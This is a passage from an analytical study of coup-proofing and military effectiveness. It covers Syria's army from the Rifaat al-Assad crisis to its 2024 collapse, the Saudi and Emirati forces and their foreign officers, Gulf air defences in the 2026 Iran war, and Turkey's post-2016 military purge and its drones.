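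*When Hafez al-Assad fell ill, Rifaat acted as a "legitimate heir"*, an account on the website of Abdul Halim Khaddam, who was foreign minister then and sided with Hafez, describes how military intelligence smuggled anti-tank weapons from units outside Damascus to the Republican Guard. The army command also moved several divisions to the edge of the city, surrounding Rifaat's troops, who had themselves surrounded Damascus. According to New Lines Magazine's *A Once Powerful Patriarch Returns to an Unrecognizable Syria*, the security chief of the Defence Companies was passing information to Hafez.

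In March Hafez made Rifaat one of three vice-presidents, a post with little power, and gave his command to another officer. Rifaat ordered his men into the city to seize power. According to the Middle East Intelligence Bulletin, Hafez flew their elderly mother to Rifaat's house, drove there without an escort and confronted him in front of her. Rifaat gave way and later went into exile.

The Defence Companies, Hafez's counterweight to the regular army, had become the most serious coup threat he ever faced. Rifaat, their commander, should have been safe because he was Hafez's brother, but the family tie gave him a claim to the succession that no ordinary general had. Hafez survived partly because he had other forces to set against Rifaat, including the regular army. It is hard to say how much the balance of forces mattered, since the two sides never fought and the brothers settled their dispute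 in a living room. Afterwards Hafez cut down the Defence Companies, and what remained became the Fourth Armoured Division. By the 2011 uprising its dominant figure was Maher al-Assad, the younger brother of President Bashar al-Assad.

### Against Israel, 1973 and 1982

On 6 October 1973 Syria attacked the Golan Heights with, by most accounts, about 1,400 tanks against fewer than 200 Israeli ones. The Syrians broke through in the south on the first night. Within four days Israeli reserves had pushed them back to where they started, and the Syrians had left some 870 tanks behind. In Lebanon in June 1982 Israeli aircraft destroyed nearly all of Syria's nineteen missile batteries in the Bekaa valley, most of them in one afternoon. Over the next few days Israeli aircraft shot down more than eighty Syrian aircraft, and Israel lost almost none in air combat. Small unmanned aircraft had helped to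 find the batteries and had imitated attacking aircraft so that the crews switched on their radars. Syrian commandos did better, slowing the Israeli advance considerably with ambushes on mountain roads.

We can't tell from these results how much of the damage coup-proofing did. Israeli crews and pilots outclassed every Arab army of the time, and Syria had no period like Iraq's in 1986–88, when the ruler lifted the restrictions and the army improved. The period after 1982 is more informative. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) argues that the army then gave up its main task of fighting foreign enemies and became more of a symbol in the regime's propaganda. Officers kept accumulating money and power, corruption grew, and the army became less able to fight.

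### Borrowed officers

When protests began in 2011 and the regime sent soldiers against Syrian towns, many of them deserted, mostly alone or in small groups. No major fighting unit defected as a whole, which the Carnegie Endowment (2015) notes would have required officers of middle or high rank. It also argues that writers overstate the role of sect in keeping officers loyal. Officers depended on the regime for housing and much else, so those who defected would have lost their homes as well as their jobs. Many lived with their families in a military suburb outside Damascus, cut off from their neighbours.

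The Assads' system held, but it left them with few troops they dared to use. They relied on the Fourth Division, the Republican Guard and the special forces, moved them from one front to another, and kept many conscripts close to barracks. Militias from Alawite and Shia communities filled the gaps. Gregory Waters's *The Slow Collapse of the Syrian Army*, published by Syria Revisited, reports that nearly 800 officers of the rank of lieutenant colonel or above died in combat between March 2011 and December 2013. Many of them were fighting beside their soldiers, so officers in a coup-proofed army do sometimes fight.

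Assad's forces were still losing, and Iran, Hezbollah and Russia saved them. Iran and Hezbollah sent fighters and, just as important, commanders. From 2014 to 2017, Iranian and Hezbollah officers coordinated the operations of the various Syrian units, according to Belhadj Klaz's *The Collapse of the Syrian Regime* (2024). Russia sent its air force in 2015. It also created, paid and supplied new army corps, and one Syrian official said his own defence ministry could not move a tank belonging to one of them without Russian approval.

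This arrangement gave Assad competent direction from officers who had no interest in taking his place, which coup-proofing rulers seldom get. But the Russians also promoted able Syrians, which alarmed him. Their favourite was Suhail al-Hassan, whose militia became the 25th Division, possibly the most effective unit in the army. Giustozzi, in *Russia and the Collapse of the Assad Regime*, quotes a Syrian source who said that the Assads disliked any strong and popular officer from outside the family, and that Maher wanted to be rid of al-Hassan. In late 2023 the regime replaced al-Hassan and moved against other officers close to Moscow.

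Russia then cut its support. Its annual spending on the regime fell 70 per cent by 2024 from a peak of around $2.5 billion in 2016–17. The number of Russian advisers fell from 671 in 2017 to about 80. Giustozzi thinks the turning point was the crackdown on these officers, more than the invasion of Ukraine. Russia had other reasons to economise, and he had no access to written records. But his thirty interviews, most of them with Syrian officers and officials, took place before the regime fell, so hindsight did not influence them. If he is right, Assad's fear of a capable general led him to lose both that general and much of his foreign help.

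### Eleven days

The opposition attacked west of Aleppo on 27 November 2024. Its main group was Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist organisation that governed most of Idlib province. Aleppo fell on 29 November, Hama on 5 December and Damascus on 8 December. New Lines Magazine's *The Disintegration of Assad’s Army* estimates that 20,000 to 30,000 attackers faced at least 60,000 army troops.

Many of those soldiers were not at their posts. Reuters' *How Assad's army collapsed in Syria* (2024) follows a conscript named Farhan al-Khouli, who earned about $40 a month and sometimes spent all of it on food, because others often stole the rations before they arrived. His outpost near Idlib should have had nine soldiers but had three, one of whom his superiors did not trust with a gun. Men with money paid their officers about $100 to stay away. An Iraqi militia commander knew of a platoon of thirty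 with only eight present. When al-Khouli's officer phoned from another post to tell him that a rebel convoy was coming and he should stand and fight, al-Khouli switched his phone to airplane mode, put on civilian clothes and walked south. Others threw down their weapons and followed him.

The defence ministry had made the shortage worse. It discharged nearly 25,000 reservists between 2023 and May 2024 as part of a plan to move to a volunteer army, and let up to 3,000 officers leave. During the offensive, Assad announced a 50 per cent rise in career soldiers' pay, but the army was already falling apart.

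Hezbollah had pulled most of its men out in October to fight Israel, and many Iranian advisers had left in the spring after Israeli air strikes. A Syrian colonel told Reuters that the army around Aleppo had relied on Hezbollah for operational command. Senior Syrian officers could not take over, partly because the Russians had taught them in 2018 to command from the rear so that fewer would be killed. Waters found that many captains but no regiment or brigade commanders were killed on the west Aleppo front in the first three days. Each company had to decide for itself whether to stay.

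Some of what happened fits Talmadge's account of armies that fear their ruler. Soldiers had complained for months on anonymous Facebook pages about thieving commanders and infiltrators in the division holding that front, but a colonel who complained openly about corruption was brought before a military court. Before the attack, the intelligence agencies gave the command in Aleppo different forecasts of where it would come. Near Hama, several commanders were ordered to withdraw while al-Hassan, whom Assad had just restored to his division, was ordered to hold. Syrian battalions briefly fought each other over the conflicting orders. Fear of arrest reportedly paralysed other commanders.

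Belhadj Klaz traces the army's collapse almost entirely to the intelligence services, which had dominated the army for decades, and treats corruption and low morale as consequences. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same services were in place in 2020, when the army lost more than 400 men in eight days of Turkish strikes and largely held its ground. Between 2020 and 2024 the allies left, the currency lost its value and the veterans went home. Coup-proofing had made the army dependent on outsiders, and it collapsed when it had to fight without them. The officers who described the collapse to journalists had an interest in blaming their superiors and foreign allies.

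Sayigh (2024), in *Anatomy of a Military Fall*, asks why the Syrian command did not remove Bashar al-Assad to save itself, as generals removed presidents in Egypt in 2011 and in Algeria and Sudan in 2019. Those armies had a political and social independence that the Syrian army lacked, because Assad's informal networks ran through its command and it recruited heavily from one community, the Alawites. The Alawites had lost tens of thousands of men defending him and were getting steadily poorer. By the end, more than 30,000 young Alawite men in the coastal region were avoiding conscription.

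In Paine's model of defection, an army that depends wholly on its ruler fights for him because it will fall when he does. Syria's officers behaved much like that in 2012, but by 2024 they had little left to defend, little chance of winning and a better prospect of surviving a defeat. The opposition had courted the minorities, and after Assad fell the new government gave soldiers who surrendered their weapons a certificate protecting them from prosecution unless they had taken part in massacres or war crimes. Between 50,000 and 70,000 reportedly accepted. Assad flew out on his last night in power without telling his brother Maher, according to Reuters' *Assad's Final Hours in Syria*.

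### Drones on both sides

HTS had a drone unit called al-Shaheen, Arabic for falcon. *Hayat Tahrir al-Sham's Drone Force* (Dass, 2024) describes workshops in houses, garages and former schools, where engineers copied captured Russian and Iranian designs and made some parts on 3D printers. Pilots trained on video games. An engineer is thought to have run the unit and reported directly to the HTS leader. The drones were all remote-controlled. Some dropped small bombs, others crashed into their targets, and the larger ones carried up to 100 kilograms of explosive. GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, puts the range of the long-range models at up to 50 kilometres, enough to hit command posts well behind the front.

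During the offensive the unit made as many as twenty strikes a day on tanks, artillery, troop concentrations and helicopters. Such strikes killed at least two brigadier generals. A year earlier, drones that most observers attribute to HTS had killed more than 100 people at the military academy in Homs. The opposition also dropped leaflets urging people to defect.

Witnesses disagree about how much the drones mattered. A senior officer said of the fighting near Hama, "The drones burned us down." A lieutenant who had retreated there with fifteen men said his side was shooting down the small ones with Kalashnikovs. Both could be accurate, since the drones differed in size and the two men may have faced different ones. West of Aleppo, the drones helped cause a panic in which soldiers abandoned more than 40 miles of front line. Around Hama, where the army fought hardest, it also faced drones but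 held for two days before losing.

The regime also had attack drones. Syria Weekly's *SPECIAL* (2024) reports that it sent 201 of them into civilian areas in the weeks before the offensive, in a campaign that Russians directed. Both sides therefore had drones, but by then only HTS had infantry who would advance behind them and a single operations room to coordinate the advance. Drones also gave HTS, which could never have built an air force, a cheap way to kill generals far from the front. That is a drawback for any ruler who hopes unmanned weapons will favour him.

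### What machines could have done for Assad

Automated units could have given Assad what he badly needed, forces that stayed at their posts. Soldiers could bribe an officer for leave or flee after a phone call, but a sensor and an automatic gun at al-Khouli's outpost would have stayed in place. Enough of them along the front might have delayed the first attack by a day or two, giving the 25th Division time to arrive. But automated weapons would have had trouble telling disguised rebels from soldiers. On the first morning, four rebels in Syrian army uniforms walked up to a guard post on a hill west of Aleppo, asked for water and killed the guards. A weapon set not to fire on men in those uniforms would have let them in too, and without that restriction it would have endangered every Syrian soldier nearby.

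Automated weapons need supplies too, and Syrian officers stole fuel and generators to sell. An automated gun stops working when its battery runs out, whereas a hungry conscript can buy bread with his own pay. The army did not lack equipment. At one base in the north, rebels captured more than fifty tanks and other vehicles that soldiers had left scattered on the parade ground.

An ally that supplies military equipment may also keep control of it. Russia modernised about twenty Syrian fighter jets but allowed them to fly only on Russian orders, while the older aircraft under Syrian command went without spare parts. Assad would probably have had to import automated weapons too, and whoever wrote their software could have had command access that he lacked. In the regime's last days, according to Daraj's *Strategic Redeployment or Retreat*, a rumour spread that the opposition had broken into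 the army's radio network and was broadcasting orders to withdraw, and soldiers used it as an excuse to leave. An automated force that accepted a forged order would have withdrawn because of the order alone.

Automatic guns could not have won back the towns that let the opposition through, or the Alawite families who were hiding their sons from the draft. They might have held the palace and the roads around it for longer. But their operators would still have been Syrians earning a few dozen dollars a month, whose president had left without telling them and whose enemies were offering to let them go home. The operators could have changed sides as easily as the soldiers did, handing the opposition working weapons.

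## Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates

Many Syrian conscripts, whose pay barely covered food, left their posts. The rulers of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), by contrast, have for decades had the money to buy almost any aircraft, missile or radar that Western governments would sell, and to hire people to run it. These two monarchies are therefore a good test of whether money and technology can remove the trade-off between a loyal army and a competent one.

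### One kingdom, two armies

Saudi Arabia is one of the three countries in Quinlivan's study of coup-proofing. Its regular forces belong to the defence ministry, while its National Guard answered to a different prince for half a century. The Guard grew out of the tribal levies with which the Saud family conquered most of Arabia, and the family designed it to defend the monarchy against plots in the regular army, according to Al-Monitor (2017). In 1969 the government arrested a large number of officers, many of them from the air force, on suspicion of planning a coup.

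Saudi Arabia's National Guard and regular army recruited from different parts of society. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the Guard had about 25,000 men, whose forefathers had fought in the Saud family's Bedouin army, and that the regular army had perhaps 50,000, who came from the towns and had no family ties to the rulers.

The division also kept the peace among the princes. Abdullah, who later became king, commanded the Guard from 1962 to 2010. His half-brother Sultan ran the defence ministry for almost all of that time, and another half-brother, Nayef, ran the interior ministry and its armed police from 1975. A prince who wanted to seize the throne would have had to defeat the other two or win them over. The drawback was that the country's ground troops had separate ministers, suppliers and training missions.

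Abdullah spent heavily on his share of the armed forces, the National Guard. Brookings' *Saudi Arabia's Quiet Transition* describes a Guard of more than 100,000 men, larger and better led than the regular army, with American advisers who had been training it since 1975. It garrisoned Riyadh, the holy cities and the oil-producing east, where a coup or an uprising would matter most. The Guard also showed it could fight in January 1991, when its units and Qatari tanks, with American air and artillery support, retook the border town of Khafji from the Iraqis.

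King Salman came to the throne in January 2015 and made his son Mohammed bin Salman defence minister. Stratfor's *A New National Guard for a New King* (2015) reported that the king might merge the National Guard into the defence ministry, and argued that doing so would mean he feared foreign enemies more than resistance within his family.

Mohammed bin Salman took control of Saudi Arabia's separate forces one at a time. In June 2017 he replaced his cousin Muhammad bin Nayef as crown prince. Bin Nayef also lost the interior ministry, and a new security agency answering to the king took over its intelligence service and counter-terrorism troops. On 4 November the king dismissed Mutaib, son of the late King Abdullah, as minister of the National Guard, and the authorities detained him that night along with many other princes, ministers and businessmen. The king gave the Guard to a minor royal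 who had commanded one of its battalions.

The crown prince now controlled every armed force in the kingdom, but he did not merge them. The defence ministry planned a joint command for the army, navy, air force, air defence and missile force. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the plan left out the National Guard, which Carnegie considers the most advanced Saudi force. Before 2017, rivalry between princes was enough to explain why the army and the Guard had so little to do with each other. They stayed separate after that rivalry ended, so the crown prince probably still wanted a second army to counterbalance the first. He may also have wanted to avoid offending the tribes whose men fill the Guard's ranks.

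### Yemen, from the air and on the ground

The Houthis, an Iranian-backed armed movement from the mountains of northern Yemen, took the capital, Sanaa, in September 2014. In March 2015 Saudi Arabia formed a coalition to restore the government they had driven out.

The Saudi air force wrecked most of Yemen's aircraft and fixed air defences in the first days of the intervention and afterwards bombed almost unopposed. It relied on American tankers for some of its refuelling until late 2018, and on foreign technicians throughout. Its bombs killed thousands of civilians, including about 140 people at a funeral in Sanaa in October 2016, but did not drive the Houthis out of the capital. Bombing alone rarely dislodges a determined force from mountains, so the failure may reflect the strategy more than the pilots' skill.

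Saudi Arabia did not send a large army to fight the Houthis. The Carnegie Endowment gives several reasons, including that the crown prince, like earlier Saudi rulers, feared a coup if too many soldiers were under arms. He also had reason to fear casualties, which Carnegie thinks were already much higher than the government admitted. The king ordered the National Guard to join the campaign in April 2015, but its main task was to defend the southern border, where Houthi raiders were overrunning Saudi outposts. Inside Yemen, Riyadh mostly paid others to fight.

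The UAE sent its own soldiers into the southern port of Aden, much of which the Houthis and their allies had taken in spring 2015. Emirati special forces arrived first, armed and trained local fighters, and directed air strikes to support them. In July these fighters retook the airport and then the city, alongside Emirati armoured vehicles landed by sea. Within a few weeks Emirati tanks helped capture the large air base at al-Anad to the north. Chatham House largely credits the UAE Presidential Guard's special forces with planning and executing the southern campaign, and judges the tribal and Islamist forces that Riyadh backed in the north less successful.

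The two campaigns differed in more than troop quality. In Aden most of the population wanted the Houthis gone and many were already fighting them, while the northern front ran through mountains close to the Houthis' home. Emirati troops also met resistance when they moved north. Chatham House thinks the UAE's new reputation owed more to chance than to careful strategy. Even so, landing an armoured force and supplying it about 1,500 kilometres from home is difficult, and the Emiratis, who have only about 1.2 million citizens, kept fighting after a single missile killed 52 of their soldiers in September 2015.

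At the height of its involvement, the UAE had around 3,500 troops in Yemen and another 3,000 supporting them from the air and sea, according to *Evolving UAE Military and Foreign Security Cooperation* (Dalton and Shah, 2021). Emirati sources said the UAE had also helped organise 90,000 Yemeni fighters. These fighters let a small country fight a large war without mobilising its own people, but they had their own aims. When the UAE began to withdraw in 2019, the Washington Institute warned that government authority in the south would probably collapse. That August, southern separatists armed by the UAE drove the Saudi-backed government out of Aden.

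### Pollack's partial exception

Kenneth Pollack, who attributes most Arab military weakness to culture, considers the UAE's forces the most capable in the Arab world. In *["Little Sparta" and the Good Problem of Capable Allies]*, Pollack and Rank (2020) describe first-rate special forces, helicopter units that outperformed comparable American ones in some demanding exercises, and an ability to supply troops far from home that few Arab armies have shown. But they estimate that only three or four ground brigades and 100 to 150 pilots have reached the top level, and call the rest of the force uneven.

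Joseph Rank had been the American defence attaché in Abu Dhabi and by then ran the Saudi business of Lockheed Martin, which sells missiles to both countries. The article also argues for helping allies like the UAE build up their forces, so neither its praise nor its conclusion is impartial. Still, the landing at Aden supports the praise.

Selection explains part of the difference. A government that needs four good brigades can choose the most able and willing recruits and train them for years. Hezbollah had the same advantage in 2006. Either culture matters less than Pollack thinks, or a small force can choose the people least affected by it. The UAE introduced conscription in 2014 and put about 50,000 men through it in three years, but professional soldiers won the country its reputation in Yemen.

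Politics is another part of the explanation. Saddam Hussein and the Assads kept their best units near the palace to protect themselves. Abu Dhabi's ruling family modelled its Presidential Guard on the US Marine Corps and sent it to fight in Yemen. Its commander, Mike Hindmarsh, was formerly Australia's top special forces general and reported directly to Crown Prince Mohammed bin Zayed (Taipei Times, 2018). An Emirati general who had led the country's best troops to victory might have become a rival to the family, but nobody in Abu Dhabi would have accepted an Australian as ruler.

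The UAE's rulers had some reason to worry about coups. In 1987 the commander of the National Guard in Sharjah, one of the seven emirates, tried to depose the emirate's ruler, who was his brother. Still, the federation has never had a series of coups like Syria's, and its citizens are few and rich. The UAE may have built good units partly because its rulers were less afraid of them from the start.

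### Officers without a following

Rulers have long hired foreign officers like Hindmarsh because they bring skill but have no clan, party or home town to call on. A foreign officer also loses his job and his right to stay when the ruler says so. In the terms of McMahon and Slantchev's model, the presidency is worth nothing to him, so a larger army does not tempt him to attempt a coup. *StrategyPage's The Saudi Arabian Armed Forces (2023)* similarly describes the kingdom's foreign technicians and trainers as largely immune to revolutionary ideas, but counts them as a lesser protection against revolt than the National Guard.

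The best figures come from a book by Athol Yates, a researcher in Abu Dhabi, which *Small Wars Journal's Western Military Expatriates in the Armed Forces of the UAE (2026)* reviews. About 5,000 Westerners of 28 nationalities have served in the Emirati forces since 1965. Their number peaked at roughly 1,300 in the early 2010s and was 940 at the end of 2024, when each cost close to $300,000 a year with overheads, for an annual total of some $282 million. They led units, worked on staffs, wrote doctrine and brought new equipment into service. Yates's sources included more than 130 people, but he had no access to the Emirati military archive and gave up interviewing former Emirati officers.

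He concludes that the Westerners made the UAE's forces more capable. This only kept the UAE level with other Gulf monarchies, which hire from the same market. It did give the UAE an advantage over regional adversaries, but the country never organised itself to use it. The book leaves out the thousands of Omanis, Jordanians and Egyptians who served alongside them, so it can't show how much of the UAE's success was due to Westerners.

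Foreigners can also import habits that do not fit. In 1973 a British brigadier designed an exercise modelled on those of the British army in Germany, in which an infantry regiment dug defensive positions in open desert. The regiment's British commander wrote home that an enemy could simply drive round them. Many expatriates also thought that mission command, which gives a junior officer an aim and leaves the method to him, did not suit Arab culture. Culture may explain the reluctance to adopt it, but so could a ruler's not wanting captains to act on their own authority. Yates found that Emirati officers often agreed to unsuitable ideas and then quietly ignored them, which limited the harm.

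A foreign officer's lack of local ties is also a weakness, because he has little reason to die for the ruler and may answer to another government. In 1970, British officers helped Qaboos bin Said overthrow his father, the sultan of Oman. They did not want to rule Oman themselves, but Britain preferred the son. Governments that supply soldiers can also refuse to send them. In April 2015, Saudi Arabia asked Pakistan, which had stationed troops in the kingdom for years, to join the war in Yemen, and Pakistan's parliament voted to stay neutral.

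Oversight by the expatriates' home countries is loose. American law requires many retired officers to get approval before they work for a foreign government, and the United States issued about 200 approvals for the UAE between 2010 and 2020. One contractor alone employed more than 200 former American personnel there between 2011 and 2016. Only sixteen of them appear in the approval records, although Yates acknowledges that subsidiaries registered in the United States may explain the gap. A few foreigners did more troubling work. According to a BuzzFeed News investigation summarised in *Gulf States Newsletter*, some members of a private company's team in southern Yemen, including former American special forces soldiers, had enlisted in the Presidential Guard before they deployed.

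### The batteries and the people who keep them running

Air and missile defence seems well suited to a rich ruler who distrusts his army. A Patriot battery, the American system that most Gulf states use, has a radar, a control station and several launchers. Its computer tracks incoming objects, estimates what they are from their speed and path, and calculates which launcher should fire and when. The crew can approve each shot or switch to a mode in which the battery fires unless they stop it, so the same equipment can serve as a decision-support system or an autonomous one. An Iranian ballistic missile can reach the nearer Gulf states in three to ten minutes, which leaves the crew little time to do more than supervise. The work requires a few hundred well-drilled people, no manoeuvres on the roads, and very little of the initiative needed in a tank battle.

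Saudi and Emirati soldiers operate their own Patriot batteries and THAAD, a second American system that intercepts ballistic missiles at much higher altitude, but they need outside help to keep these weapons running. *AGSI's Beyond the U.S. Umbrella*, published by a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, lists the training, maintenance and command links that tie them to the United States and that no other supplier can yet match. The United States provided 77 per cent of Saudi arms imports from 2021 to 2025 and 42 per cent of the UAE's. In 2021 it withdrew Patriot batteries of its own from a Saudi air base while Houthi missiles were still landing in the kingdom. A Greek battery and crew deployed to Saudi Arabia the same year.

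An attack on 14 September 2019 exposed the weakness of this sort of defence. Drones and low-flying cruise missiles, 25 by the Saudi government's count, struck the oil-processing plant at Abqaiq and the oilfield at Khurais and briefly cut Saudi oil output by about half. The Houthis claimed the attack, but Riyadh and Washington blamed Iran. Patriots and short-range weapons were protecting the area but failed to stop the attack on Abqaiq. A Patriot radar covers only one sector of the sky, and the curve of the earth hides anything flying very low until it is close. Better-trained crews might have detected something, but the kingdom had bought its defences mainly against ballistic missiles and aircraft. Divided forces may also have weakened ground security, but divided command does not explain why the radars missed the drones.

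Local crews had a clearer success in January 2022, when the Houthis fired missiles and drones at Abu Dhabi. One attack killed three people, but an Emirati THAAD battery made the system's first combat interception. A week later, American crews at an air base near the city fired their own Patriots alongside the Emiratis.

### Whose crews stopped the missiles

JINSA's *Shielded by Fire* (2025) recounts that Arab states gave limited help in shooting down Iranian drones during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. JINSA is an American institute that campaigns for closer military ties with Israel. On 23 June Iran fired fourteen missiles at Al Udeid, the American air base in Qatar. American Patriot crews did much of the shooting, alongside Qatari crews, and one missile got through. Iran had given notice, so the attack did little to test early warning. Qatar's defences performed worse in September,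 when they did not engage Israeli missiles that hit a building in Doha where Hamas officials were meeting.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran answered by firing at the Gulf states as well as Israel. *Gulf militaries claim air-defence success* (Binnie, 2026) reports the UAE defence ministry's claim that on the first day it detected 137 ballistic missiles and intercepted all but five, which fell into the sea, and that it stopped 195 of 209 drones. After three days the ministry had counted 174 ballistic missiles, none of which had hit the country, and 689 drones, of which 44 had hit it. *The Eroding Shield* (Cicurel, 2026), an analysis for JINSA from the first weeks of the war, puts the interception rate across the region above 90 per cent.

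The ministry's later totals are harder to use because sources disagree on what they count. The Elrom Center in Tel Aviv reports that the UAE had intercepted 2,256 drones, 537 ballistic missiles and 26 cruise missiles by the ceasefire of 8 April. *JINSA's Iron Dome Deployment to U.A.E. Showed Abraham Accords Defense Potential* gives the same numbers for weapons Iran launched at the country. The two accounts cannot both be right, because the ministry's early figures show that some weapons got through.

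*The Gulf's Military Transformation* attributes the Gulf states' performance in the Iran war to their integration with an American-led network. An earlier article from the same outlet, *HSToday's Iran War and the Impressive Transformation of Arab Gulf States' Defense Capabilities*, claimed that they had so far intercepted hundreds of weapons "without external help". Most of the evidence supports the later article. Before the war, the United States had sent extra Patriot and THAAD batteries to Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Jordan. American officers sat in the Gulf states' command centres, and a joint cell at Al Udeid shared information between countries. American and Israeli aircraft were also destroying launchers in Iran, which fired over 430 ballistic missiles on the first day and fewer than 30 a day in the second week.

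Interceptor numbers give a rough idea of how much of the shooting the UAE did itself. The missile expert Fabian Hoffmann, quoted in *Hindustan Times' Gulf States in Race Against Time to Repel Iran’s Counterattack*, calculated that the country had ordered fewer than 1,000 Patriot and THAAD interceptors, and a defender usually fires two or three at each ballistic missile. At two per missile, 537 missiles would have required 1,074. Some missiles fell into the sea and needed no interceptors, and South Korean interceptors in Emirati service reportedly destroyed about 29 of some 30 targets. Even so, American batteries in the country would have had to shoot down some of the missiles. Cicurel estimated in March that the UAE had used about three-quarters of its Patriot stock, so its own crews also did much of the shooting. Some of the credit for that belongs to the foreigners serving in those crews.

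Other countries lent complete crews. Israel reportedly sent the UAE an Iron Dome battery, which covers shorter ranges, and Israeli soldiers to operate it. The Greek crew in Saudi Arabia shot down two Iranian missiles aimed at oil facilities on 19 March. British gunners brought their own battery to Saudi Arabia in April, and more than 200 Ukrainian specialists went to the region to teach its forces how to stop drones cheaply.

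National forces have a clearer record in the air. *Iran's 'fire and revenge' attacks falter against Gulf air defences* (The National, 2026) reports that Qatari Typhoons shot down two Iranian bombers, and an analyst told The Jerusalem Post that Saudi and Emirati fighters had shot down missiles and drones. But on 1 March Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s. Cicurel blames ground-based air defences, while The National reports that a Kuwaiti pilot fired. Either way, the Kuwaitis failed to recognise an ally in a crowded sky, and more interceptors do not solve that problem.

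### Riyadh airport, October 2026

Saudi Arabia had a fairly easy time against Iran's ballistic missiles because it faced mostly drones. Cicurel thought it had used only about a tenth of its interceptors by late March. In October the Houthis, who were again fighting Yemen's Saudi-backed government, began firing at Saudi airports. An attack on Riyadh's main airport on 10 October killed 13 people and wounded more than 300.

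*ETV Bharat's Saudis Probe How Defense Systems Failed To Stop Deadly Houthi Attack (2026)* reports the first findings of a Saudi inquiry, as described by two officials. The Houthis sent drones ahead to open the way for cruise and ballistic missiles. The weapons flew more than 1,000 kilometres, and investigators want to know why the defences gave no earlier warning. Some Houthi warheads can change course in flight, which makes them harder to hit. *One dead in new attack on Saudi airport (2026)* reports that another strike the next day killed one person at a Saudi airport, and that the Saudis intercepted a cruise missile nearby.

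The region's shared air defences had worked well against Iran in March, with reinforcements in place and allied aircraft hunting the launchers, but they let through this attack by a much poorer enemy. One possible explanation is that the kingdom is huge and mostly desert, which is expensive to watch. Stocks may also have run low by then, since Reuters' *What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026) had reported in August that the Iran war had drained Gulf arsenals. Or the crews may have performed badly. Two days after the attack, Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, was still calling the shared defences the largest air-defence umbrella in the world, as Al Mahmoud and Harisi (2026) reported in *US and regional allies shielded by 'world's largest air-defence umbrella'*.

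### What the money bought

Purchased automation has replaced one kind of skill. In 2026 a few crews with good software did a job that would otherwise have needed hundreds of alert pilots and controllers, in armies whose rulers had reasons not to encourage initiative. The weapons were also of little use for a coup. This fits Brown and colleagues' finding that rulers look for strength outside their regular armies.

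The foreigners remained because the air-defence batteries depend on them. Each battery needs technicians, spare parts, warning data and new interceptors, and Iran attacked this support directly. It damaged an American early-warning radar in Qatar worth about $1.1 billion, much as the coalition had struck KARI's command centres in 1991. Lawfare reports that the Gulf states fired more Patriot interceptors in the first three days than Ukraine had in four years. Replacing them will take years.

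Software increases the dependence on foreign suppliers. "Military Artificial Intelligence and Digital Sovereignty Towards Defence Without Dependence", an article in the UAE's military magazine *Al Jundi*, warns that modern weapons need continual updates and outside data, so a state may own them and still lack control over how they work. It recommends contract terms on data and software, and using more than one supplier. Foreign companies and governments therefore hold part of the command access to these defences. For a king, this is safer than leaving that access with his own colonels, as long as his interests and Washington's coincide.

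Saudi Arabia's arms purchases have not given it an army that its ruler will send to take ground. *Chatham House's Should the Gulf Arab states join the war against Iran? (2026)* judged the Saudi and Emirati air forces capable of striking Iranian launchers, but in March both governments stayed on the defensive, more out of concern about Iranian retaliation than about coups. In October 2026, Saudi Arabia was still fighting in Yemen much as it had in 2015, from the air while Yemeni troops fought on the ground. The Houthis counted 124 Saudi air strikes in a single day.

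## Azerbaijan and Turkey: drones in politically controlled armies

Saudi Arabia's rulers bought modern weapons but were reluctant to send their own army to take ground. Azerbaijan sent its army to take ground in the autumn of 2020. Its presidents had kept the armed forces divided for a quarter of a century because they feared a coup, yet in forty-four days those forces won back much of the land that Armenian troops had held since the early 1990s. In the videos Azerbaijan released, armed drones did much of the destruction. Some of the drones came from Turkey, which had dismissed nearly half its generals and admirals after a failed coup in 2016 and had since used drones successfully in Syria and Libya. These wars offer the strongest evidence that unmanned weapons let a politically controlled army fight well.

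### The purge in Turkey

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. About two dozen F-16 pilots took part, in eleven fighters, and a special forces team flew to the resort of Marmaris to kill him. The government blamed followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, who denied involvement, and it kept dismissing suspected members from the military for years. Duvar English's *Over 24,000 personnel dismissed from Turkish military since failed coup attempt* cites defence ministry sources for a total of 24,256 dismissals, including 150 generals and 10,528 commissioned officers. *Turkey's post-coup crackdown, 10 years on*, by the Stockholm Center for Freedom, an advocacy group critical of Erdoğan, gives a higher total of 26,206 and reports that 150 of 326 generals and admirals were dismissed.

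Sources disagree on how many pilots the air force lost. The defence minister gave a figure of 265 in August 2016, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Pilot Shortage Abroad*. The Atlantic Council's *Turkey's fighter pilot problems* reports that the air force lost more than 300 F-16 pilots and that the number of pilots per jet fell from 1.25 to 0.8. Dawn's *Depleted by coup, Turkish air force seeks to lure back seasoned pilots* reports that Turkey had 240 F-16s, so that fall implies a loss of only about 108 pilots, far fewer than 300. Perhaps many of the dismissed pilots held staff or training posts.

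The air force was already short of pilots before the coup. Arabian Aerospace's *Turkey faces serious test over training capabilities* reports that 251 experienced pilots resigned after a 2012 law shortened compulsory service, and that by May 2016 the air force was 554 pilots short. The purge made the shortage much harder to fix because it removed the people who would have trained the replacements. The Atlantic Council estimates that a new pilot needs four years at the academy, about fifteen months to qualify and at least three years of flying with experienced colleagues. The United States had no instructors to spare, and American export rules kept Pakistan, which flies the same jet, from training Turkish pilots on it. In 2017 the government ordered 330 former pilots back for four years and threatened to revoke their civil licences if they refused. Around the same time it dismissed another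 25 pilots, Al-Monitor reported.

Turkish jets kept flying, but their main job was to bomb preselected targets in the mountains of northern Iraq. Kurdish guerrillas there had little to shoot back with, and a drone could do much of that work.

### The president's son-in-law

Turkey bought American surveillance drones in the 1990s and later Israeli ones, some of which crashed. *The Role of Turkish Drones in Azerbaijan's Increasing Military Effectiveness*, in the journal Insight Turkey, says that Turkey pushed ahead with its own drones after requests to the United States for more went unanswered. It did not develop armed drones to replace the pilots it purged. The same article reports that Turkish forces had 144 drones by 2020, including 110 TB2s. The TB2 is a slow, remote-controlled propeller aircraft that circles for many hours and drops small laser-guided bombs. It is cheap. Poland paid about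 $67 million for six, with ground stations, weapons and training.

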